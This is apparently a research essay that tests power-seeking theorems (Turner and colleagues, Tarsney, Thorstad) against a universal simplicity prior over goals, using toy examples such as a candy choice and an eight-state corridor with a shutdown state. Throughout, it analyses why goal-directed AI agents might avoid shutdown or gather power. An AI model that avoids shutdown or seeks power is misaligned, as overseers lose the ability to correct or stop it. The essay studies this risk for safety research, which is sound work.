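They do not report how many programs lacked a read or a write. If the end marker, the read instruction and the write instruction are equally likely at each position, the chance that both instructions appear before the end marker is one in three, so about two thirds of randomly drawn programs would fail this test alone. Without a read, a program's output cannot depend on what the agent does, and without a write, the program cannot vary the reward.

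Almost 40% of the programs that passed the filter had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many programs of 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them. To get a precise average from fewer runs, their sampler drew more from the groups of programs that added most to the score's uncertainty. This shifted sampling from programs of fewer than 20 symbols to those of 20 to 40. The sampler corrected for the shift when computing the average, so the uneven sampling didn't change the quantity being estimated. The earlier filtering did change it, because the discarded programs no longer count.

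The resulting scores looked sensible. With long enough trials, an approximation of AIXI scored highest, followed by several standard learning methods in the expected order. An agent that acted at random scored zero by design, because one bit of each program decides whether to reverse the sign of all rewards. The other agents kept their order after small changes to the language. This is some evidence that an ordinary language avoids the worst cases of Hibbard and of Leike and Hutter, though Legg and Veness call it a single data point.

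Ozelim and Zenil also had to select their tasks, because random draws would have produced too many short and easy ones. They left out tasks in which every example had the same output or the prior already gave the right answer more than 70% of the probability. They also set quotas for length and complexity. After this selection, the best possible predictor for the original prior did worse on one family of tasks than guessing every symbol at random. Its average loss was 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for random guessing.

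The same issue arises with goals. We can see how large this issue is in the small reward language for the robot that chooses between Off on the left and rooms A and B on the right. Under average reward, only the rewards in Off, A and B matter.

| Optimal first move | Equal weighting | Robot language |
|---|---|---|
| Only right | 37.5% | 17.2% |
| Only left | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Both | 50.0% | 75.9% |

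In the robot language, going right is optimal with probability 93% and going left with probability 83%. Both numbers are high because 76% of the probability is on indifferent reward functions, for which both moves are optimal. Most of that 76% comes from the one-bit program for "zero everywhere".

If we discard the indifferent reward functions, as Legg and Veness discarded trivial environments, going right is optimal with probability 71%, compared with 75% under equal weighting. That 71% still depends on a few short programs. Three of the language's five-bit codes match no state, which is just enough to let us shorten the program for "reward 1 in Off" from five bits to three. That change lowers the probability to exactly 50%.

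## What does "most goals seek power" mean, and what does the new weighting break?

Shortening a single program by two bits removed the robot's tendency to go right. Counting goals would have given the same answer before and after, because program length doesn't affect which reward functions exist. "Most goals seek power" is a counting claim, meaning it gives no goal more weight than its relabelled versions. Researchers have made this claim precise in at least three ways.

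A small example is enough to compare them. An agent can take candy now, or it can wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It keeps whatever it picks forever. This map has the same shape as the robot's, with candy in place of Off, so waiting is the power-seeking action. Unless noted otherwise, the agent maximises average reward, so only the rewards of the three final states matter.

### Independent rewards

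One way to define "most goals" is to draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution and ask which action is more likely to be optimal. If the distribution is continuous, ties have probability zero, and candy, chocolate and the hug are equally likely to have the highest reward. Waiting leads to two of these three outcomes, so it is optimal with probability 2/3. This holds whether the rewards follow a uniform distribution or a bell curve. If waiting led to 99 outcomes instead of two, it would be optimal with probability 99%.

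The agent's patience matters. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state's reward. The candy state and the waiting state are equally likely to have the higher reward, so waiting is optimal for this agent with probability only 1/2.

Turner and colleagues also measure the power of a state, which is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent can get from that state onward, averaged over the distribution of goals. If the agent is very patient and rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the candy state has a power of 1/2 and the waiting state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

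Moving to a more powerful state isn't always optimal for most goals, though. On the podcast AXRP, Turner gives the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Upgrading the teleporter to reach the last place would add a little power, but for most destinations it would be a waste of time.

### At least half of every orbit

Independent rewards are a special assumption, since most goals that people can describe tie the rewards of many states together. Turner and colleagues found a version of the claim that doesn't assume independence. It uses a reward function's orbit, which is the set of functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. Most goals favour an action if, in every orbit, at least as many functions make it strictly better than the alternative as make it strictly worse.

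Suppose the rewards for candy, chocolate and the hug are 3, 2 and 1. Rearranging them gives six reward functions. Candy is best in two of them, and waiting is best in the other four. The proof that candy can never win such a count needs only one swap:

1. Suppose a reward function makes candy strictly better than waiting. Then candy has a higher reward than both chocolate and the hug.
2. Swap the rewards of candy and chocolate. Chocolate now has the highest reward, so waiting is strictly better.
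3. Repeating the swap restores the original function. Two different functions that favour candy therefore never turn into the same function that favours waiting.
4. So every orbit has at least as many members that favour waiting as members that favour candy.

The general theorem requires the final outcomes reachable after one action to include a copy of those reachable after the other, meaning that swapping some pairs of states must turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. Under discounted reward, the copy must also match at every step. The candy environment fails this stricter test because waiting takes an extra step.

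The theorem applies to shutdown if we model it as a state with no way out. As long as the agent could instead stay forever in some other state, at least half of the reward functions in every orbit make it optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player dies at once, the game ends in one state, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of endings and cycles. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

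The theorem guarantees only "at least half". In the candy example, the count is four to two instead of three to three because the hug provides a second swap. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million such swaps must have a more lopsided count. In the AXRP interview, Turner describes a later result that the vast majority of a goal's permuted versions favour power-seeking.

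The theorem also covers probability distributions over goals. To permute a distribution D, we apply the same rearrangement to every goal in it. Let D′ be the result of swapping candy and chocolate throughout D. If candy is optimal for a goal, waiting is optimal for the swapped goal, and the same holds in reverse. So if D makes candy more likely to be optimal than waiting, then

P(waiting under D′) ≥ P(candy under D) > P(waiting under D) ≥ P(candy under D′).

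At least half of the permuted versions of any distribution therefore make waiting at least as likely to be optimal as candy. When rewards are independent, rearranging the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so its only permuted version is itself, and the conclusion must hold for it.

### Random utility functions

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees instead of rewards for states. The agent's choices and chance events together lead to one of at least three outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises expected utility. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome.

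To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as each of its permutations.
- It is regular, so it rules out no region of possible utility functions.
- It gives probability zero to functions that value all outcomes equally, on the grounds that a system without preferences hardly counts as an agent.

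The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent, and Tarsney's conclusions have to hold for every distribution of this kind. In the candy example, a new calculation from these conditions gives waiting a probability of exactly 2/3 for every such distribution, if the agent tosses a coin to choose between equally good actions.

Tarsney compares four definitions of having more power. In each, a position is more powerful if it offers a larger set of lotteries, but the meaning of "larger" differs.

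| The larger set contains... | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| the smaller set, and more | more than half the time |
| the smaller set, with room to spare in every direction | almost surely |
| a relabelled copy of the smaller set, and more | at least half the time |
| a relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | more than half the time |

When the agent has room to adjust the probabilities in every direction, it can always shift a little more probability to an outcome it prefers. Without that room, the additional lotteries may be worthless. Suppose one action gives candy with probability 1/2, chocolate with 1/3 and a hug with 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities, in the same order, of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second action offers the first action's lottery with candy and chocolate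 swapped, plus one more lottery. But an agent prefers the second action only if it likes chocolate more than candy, which is true half the time.

Survival fits the simplest of these definitions. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and with some idealisation, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit the definition so neatly, because nearly every action trades some possibilities for others.

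Many pairs of positions also have no ranking by power. Suppose one position lets the agent rule out any one of three outcomes, leaving the other two at 50% each. A second lets it raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third expects 1 from the first position and 0.8 from the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to just one outcome and 0 to the others expects 0.5 from the first position and 0.6 from the second. Some symmetric distributions consist almost entirely of agents of the first kind, and others almost entirely of the second. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose.

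The predictions are stronger if an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer another position to that one, and many would make large sacrifices or take large risks to reach it. Almost absolute power is almost as attractive, because a slight change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. Tarsney thinks that if no agent can hope to come close to absolute power, the general tendency towards power may be of relatively little help in predicting how agents will behave.

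### Why a universal prior is not symmetric

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who has also studied whether power-seeking follows from most desires, once answered critics by asking which probability distribution over desires they would use instead. The three approaches above all rely on symmetry. Independent rewards are symmetric under relabelling, the orbit count includes each permuted version once, and Tarsney assumes symmetry outright. The universal prior is another answer to Gallow's question, and it is not symmetric.

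For example, consider an environment of a thousand numbered states, half with a reward of 1 and the rest with 0. A short program can assign the 1s to the first 500 states. If that program takes 100 bits, this reward function has a probability of at least 2^-100. But its orbit has about 2^995 members, so their average probability is at most about 2^-995. Over 95% of the members have no program shorter than 990 bits, whatever the reference machine. An orbit count would give every member equal weight.

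Someone can design a machine for which the symmetry holds in a single environment, as in the earlier construction that flips rewards at random. But on any fixed machine, the symmetry fails in large enough environments, because orderly arrangements still have short programs as the number of arrangements grows.

Tarsney's other two conditions are easier to handle. A universal prior gives positive probability to every list of fractions, and every region with any width contains such lists, which is enough for Tarsney's proofs. It also gives positive probability to constant functions, but we can discard those, as we did for the robot. The symmetry is harder to do without, but only the results about relabelled copies depend on it. If one set of lotteries contains another, the larger set's best lottery is at least as good as the smaller set's for every utility function, so this result holds under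 any prior.

The No Free Lunch theorems have the same weak point. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* proves that search methods tie on average only if all functions in the same orbit are equally likely. A probability distribution picked at random has probability zero of meeting this condition. Even if all possible functions are equally likely, the set of them must include every rearrangement of each member. For five states with rewards of 0 or 1, their formula implies that only 63 of about 4.3 billion possible sets do. Ruling out very different values for neighbouring inputs excludes some rearrangements.

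The slightest asymmetry breaks an exact tie between search methods. But power-seeking theorems claim that one action does at least as well as another, which can remain true when the symmetry is only slightly broken. In small environments, a difference of one or two bits in program length is enough to reverse the conclusion.

### The candy example with program lengths

Suppose there are three goals, one rewarding only candy, one only chocolate and one only the hug. Waiting is optimal for the chocolate and hug goals, so with equal weights it is optimal with probability 2/3. Now suppose the shortest programs for candy, chocolate and the hug take 3, 5 and 6 bits, and we ignore all longer programs. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, a ratio of 8:2:1. The probability that waiting is optimal falls to (2 + 1)/(8 + 2 + 1) = 3/11, or about 27%.

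Nothing in the shape of the map determines which goal has the three-bit program. There are six ways to assign the three lengths:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Probability that waiting is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 5 bits | 6 bits | 27% |
| 3 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 27% |
| 5 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits | 82% |
| 5 bits | 6 bits | 3 bits | 82% |
| 6 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | 91% |
| 6 bits | 5 bits | 3 bits | 91% |

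Four of the six favour waiting, consistent with the orbit theorem, which guarantees at least three. The theorem applies to the universal prior, as it does to any other distribution. But it is about most permuted versions of the prior, and someone who adopts a universal prior adopts only one of them. If that one is in the top row, waiting has a probability of 27%, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

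The average over the six rows is exactly 2/3, and would be the same for any other program lengths, because each weight belongs to candy in one third of the assignments and to an outcome of waiting in the other two thirds. Concentrating the probability changes only how far the individual rows are from this average. With lengths of 5, 5 and 6 bits, the three goals get 40%, 40% and 20% of the probability. Waiting then gets 60% or 80%, so it is more likely than taking the candy in all six assignments. Once a single goal holds more than half the probability, taking the candy is more likely in the two assignments where candy is that goal. If one goal holds 99%, waiting gets at least 99% in four rows and at most 1% in the other two.

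This changes what the figure of 2/3 means for actual agents. If we drew a hundred agents using equal weights, about 67 would wait. With a prior that gives 99% to one goal, nearly all hundred would wait or nearly all would take the candy, and 2/3 would reflect only our uncertainty about which to expect. Someone who has no idea which goals have short programs could reasonably average over the rows and keep the old answer. But the program lengths for a given language and environment are facts we can investigate, and anyone who learns them should use them instead of averaging.

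According to a new derivation, each permuted version of a universal prior is itself universal, because we can build a machine that runs the original programs and then rearranges the rewards. The orbit theorem therefore compares machines that differ only in how they label their outputs. At least half of these machines make waiting at least as likely to be optimal as candy, but nobody picks a reference machine at random from this set. Under the original machine, power-seeking goals also have a guaranteed minimum probability because some useful swaps have short descriptions, but that minimum can be very small.

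A small difference in program length can reverse the conclusion. If chocolate and the hug have equally long programs and candy's program is one bit shorter, the two actions are equally likely to be optimal. If it is two bits shorter, the probability that waiting is optimal falls to 1/3. With a thousand equally simple outcomes behind the wait, candy's program would need to be about ten bits shorter than theirs to offset their number, and changing the reference machine can easily shift description lengths by that much.

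The numerical measure of power also reverses. In the top row of the table, a very patient agent can expect an average reward of 0.73 in the candy state and 0.27 in the waiting state, because most of the probability is on the goal of having candy. By Turner and colleagues' definition, the candy state would therefore have more power, even though the agent has no choices left there. To ask whether a universal prior favours power-seeking, we have to define power by the options an action leaves open, without reference to the prior. Otherwise, changing the probabilities would also change the definition of power.

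### Dreamland and the choice of states

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the counting method fails even before we consider which goals are simple. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, which might be internal processes such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The orbit theorem then implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland.

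In the candy example, suppose the candy comes in ten colours and we count each colour as a final state. The agent then has ten possible outcomes if it doesn't wait and two if it does. With independent rewards, the probability that waiting is optimal falls from 2/3 to 1/6. The extra states reverse which option has more outcomes, although few people would expect an agent's choice to depend on the candy's colour.

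Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If advanced agents would enter Dreamland, designers could easily remove the danger by adding harmless states to shutdown, which would make it attractive. If agents would not enter, because they would see that all its states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and we can't infer that they avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

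Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar problem in the interview with Turner: the Pac-Man result depends on what the screen shows when the game ends. If each ending shows a different score, there are many final states, and most goals favour staying alive. If every game ends with the same screen, the argument fails. Turner agreed that under average reward, agents would then not necessarily tend to stay alive, and suggested looking instead at agents that discount the future slightly, since what happens before the final screen still matters to them. That may fix the Pac-Man example, but it doesn't help with Dreamland, where an agent can spend all its time among as many states as we add.

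The best reply is to accept that agents would treat Dreamland's states as much the same and give up equal counting. The orbit theorem is correct for any list of states we start with, but it provides no way to decide which differences between states an agent's goals are likely to track, whereas a prior over goals does. Under a universal prior, a goal that singles out one sheep-counting state among a million needs extra bits to specify that state, so adding states to Dreamland adds little total weight. This removes the absurd result that almost any agent would be drawn to Dreamland if it had enough harmless states.

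The reply also discounts the thousands of Pac-Man endings that made staying alive look so attractive. Someone who answers Thorstad this way can still argue that agents will probably avoid shutdown, but only from the weights of particular goals. So I think the Dreamland objection succeeds against the unweighted count, though not against every argument for power-seeking.

### Do permuted goals tell us anything about a real agent?

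Thorstad's other main objection is that facts about permuted goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. If an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, it will shut itself down, no matter how many permutations of those values would lead it to do something else.

The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, but Thorstad doubts this. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values gives a person who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. A slightly different upbringing would not plausibly have produced that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it hardly makes crime more likely. Thorstad thinks the same applies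 to a capable AI system that has learned its values from reasonably good training data.

Turner and colleagues could answer that their theorem shows what a forecaster can conclude without information that separates a goal from its permuted versions, not how agents acquire values. Anyone who predicts that a system will accept shutdown therefore needs such information, for example about how its designers specified the goal. Turner and colleagues warn that even designers who try to specify a good goal may struggle to avoid versions that reward harmful power-seeking.

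A stronger reply uses program length to measure how close a permuted goal is to the original. A program that computes one goal can be extended slightly to swap the rewards of two states. If both states are easy to name, the swap might add 20 bits, and the permuted goal would have at least about a millionth of the original's probability. Scrambling a thousand states without any pattern can add thousands of bits, and the permuted goal may then have practically no probability. Under the universal prior, most permutations are therefore irrelevant, as Thorstad says, but a few simple ones still count.

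This reply works only if closeness in program length resembles closeness in training. Swapping the values of helping and robbing takes very few bits, yet Thorstad's example is convincing because upbringing makes that swap so unlikely. A prior based only on program length contains no information about upbringing or training data. Until we add that information, the forecast depends on which outcomes in the environment have the shortest descriptions, and whether the agent reaches them by keeping its options open or by giving them up.

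## Which goals are simplest, and do they favour power?

Nobody has listed the shortest reward programs in a universal language for an environment with a shutdown state, so we have to guess what they are. This is easier than it sounds because a reward program only prints one number per state, and the shortest programs print lists with an obvious pattern.

### The likely candidates

Five reward functions are probably near the top of the list in most languages:

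- A constant, which gives every state the same reward.
- A raw state variable. If the states are numbered from 0, a program that counts upwards gives each state its own number as a reward. If a state consists of several quantities, such as a robot's position, speed and battery charge, a program that copies one of them is also short.
- The negative of a state variable.
- "Be in the first-numbered state", which is a 1 followed by zeros.
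- A step counter. This needs a clock in the state, and the program copies the clock.

A constant reward function makes every action optimal. Turner has guessed that it is the simplest reward function, and that other very simple ones probably also make both the power-seeking action and its alternative optimal.

Whether the other four favour power depends on the environment. A robot that maximises its battery charge has a reason to stay near a charger and keep running. If the designers had instead recorded the energy used since the last charge, an equally short program would reward draining the battery. Rewarding the step count favours staying on if the counter stops at shutdown, but if the counter keeps running, the agent gets the same rewards either way. In a finite environment, the counter must stop at some maximum or start again from zero. If every policy leads to the same maximum, an agent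 that maximises average reward is indifferent between them.

### "Maximise X" and "minimise X"

Putting a minus sign in front of a reward function takes only a few extra bits. Since negating twice restores the original, the description lengths of R and −R differ by at most those few bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, apply this fact to a different problem, working out what a person wants from what they do. They explain behaviour by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. If we negate the reward and use a planner that pursues the negative of the reward it receives, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. Both explanations fit everything the person does and have nearly the same length, so a preference for simplicity can't tell a reasonable human reward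 function from its opposite.

In the power-seeking theorems, the agent always acts optimally, so the planner is fixed. Negating the reward then changes the behaviour, and a prior over goals has to divide its probability between an agent that maximises X and one that minimises it.

A difference of a few bits can still greatly affect how probability is divided between a goal and its negation. If the negation adds three bits, the shorter goal is eight times as likely as the longer one. Both are still far more likely than a goal that takes hundreds of extra bits.

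OpenAI once made this change by accident while training a language model on human ratings of its text, a project described in *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). According to a passage quoted in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped a second term in the calculation, and the model ended up writing natural language with a negative tone. The accident is good evidence that opposite goals can be very close together in code. It is weak evidence about how often training produces the wrong goal, because this was a programming error in the reward itself.

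However, reversing a goal doesn't always reverse whether it favours power. "Be in room A" requires the agent to reach one room, while its negative only requires the agent to stay out, which it can do almost anywhere, including in shutdown. A commenter in an online discussion of Turner's work gave another example, a chess variant in which a player wins by forcing the opponent to deliver checkmate. The aim is the opposite of ordinary chess, but the first half of a game looks much the same, because in both games a player needs a dominant position before they can force the opponent to do anything.

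### A corridor with eight states

A small invented language shows how the weights of these goals add up. Eight states, numbered 0 to 7, form a corridor. State 0 is permanent shutdown. The agent starts in state 1, can stay where it is or move one step left or right, and maximises average reward. The table lists each goal's assumed program length and its weight, in units of 1/512 to avoid fractions.

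| Goal | Reward | Length | Weight | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same in every state | 1 bit | 256 | either |
| Maximise s | the state's number | 3 bits | 64 | avoid shutdown |
| Minimise s | minus the state's number | 4 bits | 32 | shut down |
| At 0 | 1 in state 0, otherwise 0 | 4 bits | 32 | shut down |
| Not at 0 | −1 in state 0, otherwise 0 | 5 bits | 16 | avoid shutdown |
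| At k (k from 1 to 7) | 1 in state k, otherwise 0 | 8 bits each | 14 in total | avoid shutdown |
| Not at k (k from 1 to 7) | −1 in state k, otherwise 0 | 9 bits each | 7 in total | either |

The weights add up to 421. The indifferent goals (the constant and the seven "not at k" goals) account for 263, or 62%. Among the rest, goals that avoid shutdown account for 94 out of 158, or 59.5%. If we instead weight the eight "at" goals equally, the share that avoids shutdown is seven out of eight, or 87.5%.

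Two independent draws from this prior give the same goal 41% of the time, and in most of those cases both draws are the constant. If we discard the indifferent goals, as in the robot example, the figure falls to 26%, about what four equally likely goals would give.

With so few goals holding most of the weight, a one-bit difference in program length can decide the result. Suppose "minimise s" takes three bits and "maximise s" takes four. The weighted share of goals that avoid shutdown falls from 59.5% to 39.2%, while the share with every goal counted equally stays at 87.5%. An ordinary language could produce this swap. A program that counts down from 7 to 0 prints the rewards 7, 6, 5 and so on, which favour the same behaviour as "minimise s" without any minus sign. In a language whose basic loop counts down, that program could easily be shorter than the one for "maximise s".

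The machine in *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, by contrast, assigns its shortest programs to a chosen outcome. The post suggests choosing a machine that matches the biases of the actual training process, but acknowledges that this is hard. Until someone does it, the theory doesn't determine which of the two loops is right.

The numbering of the states matters even more than the direction of counting. We can keep all the program lengths the same and change only the number assigned to shutdown, while the agent can still reach every other state.

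| Number of the shutdown state | Share that avoids shutdown, without indifferent goals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% |
| 7 | 53.8% |
| any number from 1 to 6 | 98.6% |

If shutdown has an ordinary number such as 4, "maximise s" leads to state 7, and both "minimise s" and "at 0" lead to state 0. Only the eight-bit program "at 4" still makes shutdown the best choice. Averaged over all eight numbers, the share is 88%, close to the equal count.

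The simplest goals mostly favour survival unless shutdown is easy to describe, which it might be in real systems. A shutdown state has a very short description if every variable is zero or if the designers have labelled it "off", but not if it is one unmarked configuration among billions.

### How much power do these goals call for?

An AI system can avoid shutdown without seeking a lot of power. Thorstad points out that most people want to be paid for their work, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI systems will value some power therefore doesn't show that they will seek enough of it to disempower humanity.

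We can separate these claims in the corridor by letting position stand for the amount of resources an agent controls. With shutdown at 0, "maximise s" and "at 7" send the agent to the far end, and together they hold 42% of the weight on goals that aren't indifferent. Another 18% belongs to goals that avoid shutdown but require only staying in the corridor or reaching some intermediate position. Open-ended behaviour in this example comes mainly from rewarding a raw state variable, because more of it is always better, while a goal that names one state is satisfied once the agent gets there.

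However, a goal of being shut down can also involve power-seeking. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) warns that an AI system built to want shutdown may still gather power if it can't shut itself down, possibly to become able to do so. The paper concludes that any capability that would let the agent gain dangerous power should first let it shut down quickly, and should lead it to do so.

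Suppose a locked door blocks state 0 and the only key is in state 7. "Maximise s", "minimise s", "at 0" and "at 7" now all lead the agent to state 7, where it picks up the key. These four goals hold 31% of the total weight. Fetching the key is also optimal for every other goal, since the trip doesn't lower average reward and the agent can always come back. Swapping the lengths of "maximise s" and "minimise s" doesn't change this result. The key only adds options, and we saw earlier that adding options never makes an agent worse off under any prior. Entering shutdown is different because it means giving up every other state.

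### What happens when we add states?

If we lengthen the corridor to 1,024 states, 1,023 of the 1,024 "at" goals avoid shutdown, so the share that avoids shutdown rises from 87.5% to 99.9% when all goals count equally. When goals are weighted by program length, the share rises only from 59.5% to 60.0%.

The reason is that naming one of N states takes about log₂ N bits, so each time we double the number of states, we double the number of programs that name one but halve the weight of each. In the corridor, an "at k" program consists of five fixed bits and a code for k, so with N states each has a weight of 1/32 × 1/N. The N − 1 programs together weigh 1/32 × (1 − 1/N), which never exceeds 1/32.

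The short programs don't get longer. "Maximise s" and "not at 0" together weigh 5/32, and "minimise s" and "at 0" together weigh 4/32. Dividing everything by 1/32 gives

share that avoids shutdown = (5 + (1 − 1/N)) / (9 + (1 − 1/N)).

As N grows, this approaches 6/10.

| States | Length of "at k" | Equal count | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 bits | 87.5% | 59.5% |
| 64 | 11 bits | 98.4% | 59.9% |
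| 1,024 | 15 bits | 99.9% | 60.0% |

The derivation of this saturation from Kraft's inequality is new, and it doesn't require state codes of equal length. If the programs that name a state begin with c fixed bits, followed by any prefix-free code for the state, their total weight is at most 2^-c for any number of states. A universal prior also includes other programs, but the probability of "at 0" still stays above some fixed positive value as the environment grows. Its program needs only the number of states and a fixed number of further bits, and renormalising cancels the contribution of the bits for the number of states. If state 0 is shutdown, the share that avoids shutdown can't approach 100% as the number of states grows.

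A universal prior spreads a fixed fraction of its probability evenly over all reward functions, including those with no pattern. We can imitate this in the corridor language by adding programs that list a reward of 0 or 1 for every state, and giving them a total weight of 1/16. Avoiding shutdown is optimal for nearly all of the lists that aren't indifferent to it. The weighted share becomes 63.1% with eight states and 63.6% with 1,024, so the patternless goals raise the share, but it still levels off as states are added.

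The share of weight on reward programs that favour avoiding shutdown can be high even when it saturates, meaning that the short programs set it and adding states hardly changes it. In the corridor of 1,024 states, if shutdown has an ordinary number, this share is more than 99.9% of the weight on programs that aren't indifferent.

This also makes adding harmless states to shutdown, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, a less effective way to make shutdown attractive. Suppose we replace state 0 with 1,017 harmless states that all have position 0 and differ only in a label. Only 7 of the 1,024 "at" goals now avoid shutdown, so the equal count falls from 87.5% to 0.7%. The weighted share falls only from 59.5% to 50.1%, because the short programs read the position and not the label. The same arithmetic supports Thorstad's remark that adding bad options does little to make bad values more likely.

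The number of outcomes does matter in one computer chess experiment. A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it finds. When researchers replaced the scoring rule with random numbers, programs that looked further ahead still beat those that didn't, and they tended to choose moves that left them with many legal moves later on. This is because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random number. Each position gets an independent score, as in the theorems with independent rewards. A short scoring program can't produce independent scores for millions of positions, so the experiment supports the counting claim for random goals but not for simple ones.

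### Do simple goals tend to produce power-seeking?

People sometimes quote the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in support of this idea. Shah said that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would probably behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because an explicit function has to be relatively simple and simple utility functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. Shah made this remark while arguing against the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent must pursue goals because it must maximise some utility function. We can describe any behaviour as maximising utility by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, so even a robot that constantly twitches counts as a perfect maximiser.

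Shah's remark seems plausible for goals about states, but goal-directed behaviour need not be power-seeking. An agent that walks straight to state 0 because it aims to be there is as goal-directed as one that walks to state 7. The remark is also weaker if the utility function can refer to actions, since "choose the action whose name comes first" is a very short rule.

In a discussion with Turner, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo offered an intuition against the claim that most utility functions lead to power-seeking. If a fair proportion of an agent's actions are random, any simple utility function will eventually fail to predict one of them. A very simple agent may therefore correspond only to extremely complex utility functions. Weighting goals by their length is different from weighting agents by their length, because a twitching robot can have a short program even if no short reward function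 describes its behaviour.

Turner replied that reward functions have a structure that favours power. Rewards usually add up over time, and a simple reward function usually can't depend on the exact history of the world, so it has to reward something that can happen in many situations and at many times. An agent that has found a way to earn such rewards can earn more by protecting itself and continuing. This structure may be missing from utility functions over whole histories, but Turner suggested that the power-seeking ones "might have most of the measure" (most of the probability) under a simplicity prior.

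Turner suggested this might be true but did not prove it. In the corridor, it is false if we include indifferent goals, because goals that strictly favour avoiding shutdown hold only 22% of the total weight. If we exclude indifferent goals, the claim is true, since goals that favour avoiding shutdown hold 59.5% of the remaining weight, but the one-bit swap makes it false. When shutdown has an ordinary number, the claim is true by a wide margin.

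The argument from accumulating rewards relies on an assumption about what happens after shutdown. In the corridor, state 0 continues to pay its reward forever, so "at 0" accumulates reward as steadily as any other goal. Suppose instead that all rewards stop at shutdown. "At 0" and "not at 0" then become indifferent under average reward, and the constant may stop being indifferent:

| Value of the constant reward | Share that avoids shutdown, without indifferent goals |
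|---|---|
| 1 per step | 91% |
| 0 per step | 71% |
| −1 per step | 21% |

A constant reward of 1 per step makes it best to keep going for as long as possible, and a constant of −1 makes it best to stop at once. Since the constant has the shortest program and most of the probability, its sign determines the outcome. Turner's argument is therefore strongest when rewards are positive and end at shutdown. If the reward is negative at every step, accumulation favours shutting down.

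### Goals that read a log of actions

Turner and Ofer disagreed about environments with a complete log of the agent's actions, partly over which goals are short. Turner thought a log makes any behaviour easy to reward, since a short program can check whether the log begins with the desired actions.

Turner thought this was much harder with rewards that ignore the log. Apart from the goal that values dying most, Turner could think of few examples that don't favour instrumental behaviour such as staying alive. Ofer pointed out that constant reward functions give no reason to seek power and are trivial to write, with or without a log. Turner agreed, but maintained that there are fewer distinct ways to write a reward function that gives no reason to seek power if it ignores the log. Turner challenged Ofer to write a reward function for Pac-Man, based only on the state of the game, that makes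 it optimal to begin by circling the level counterclockwise. Such functions provably exist, but they seem harder to specify.

A related construction in Armstrong and Mindermann makes Turner's point more general. For any policy, they define a reward function that gives 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. Describing this function takes only a few more bits than describing the policy. So if rewards can depend on actions, every simple behaviour is optimal for some simple goal, whether or not the behaviour preserves options.

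Ofer's main reply was that few log-reading goals are short, since an arbitrary function of ten two-way choices needs a separate entry for each of the 1,024 possible sequences. But the prior depends on the weights of these goals, not their number.

We can calculate those weights in the same way as for states. The programs that reward one exact sequence of opening actions consist of some fixed bits and a code for the sequence. By Kraft's inequality, their total weight is limited however long the log becomes. If the language treats two actions alike, half of this weight favours each of them as the first move. Suppose log-reading goals hold a fraction q of the weight that isn't indifferent, and a fraction p of the other goals favours the power-seeking action. The overall share is then

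(1 − q) × p + q/2.

With p = 59.5% and q = 20%, the share is 57.6%. Under equal counting, almost all reward functions in the logged environment depend on the log, so q is close to 1 and the share is close to 50%, which is why Turner found no tendency towards power among most goals there. Under a universal prior, q stays below 1 as the log grows. A tendency among the other goals can therefore remain, as Ofer suspected, although the log-reading goals weaken it. But the simplicity prior doesn't remove the log-reading goals, as Turner suspected, and if one action has a shorter name than the other, the weight of those goals won't split evenly between the two actions.

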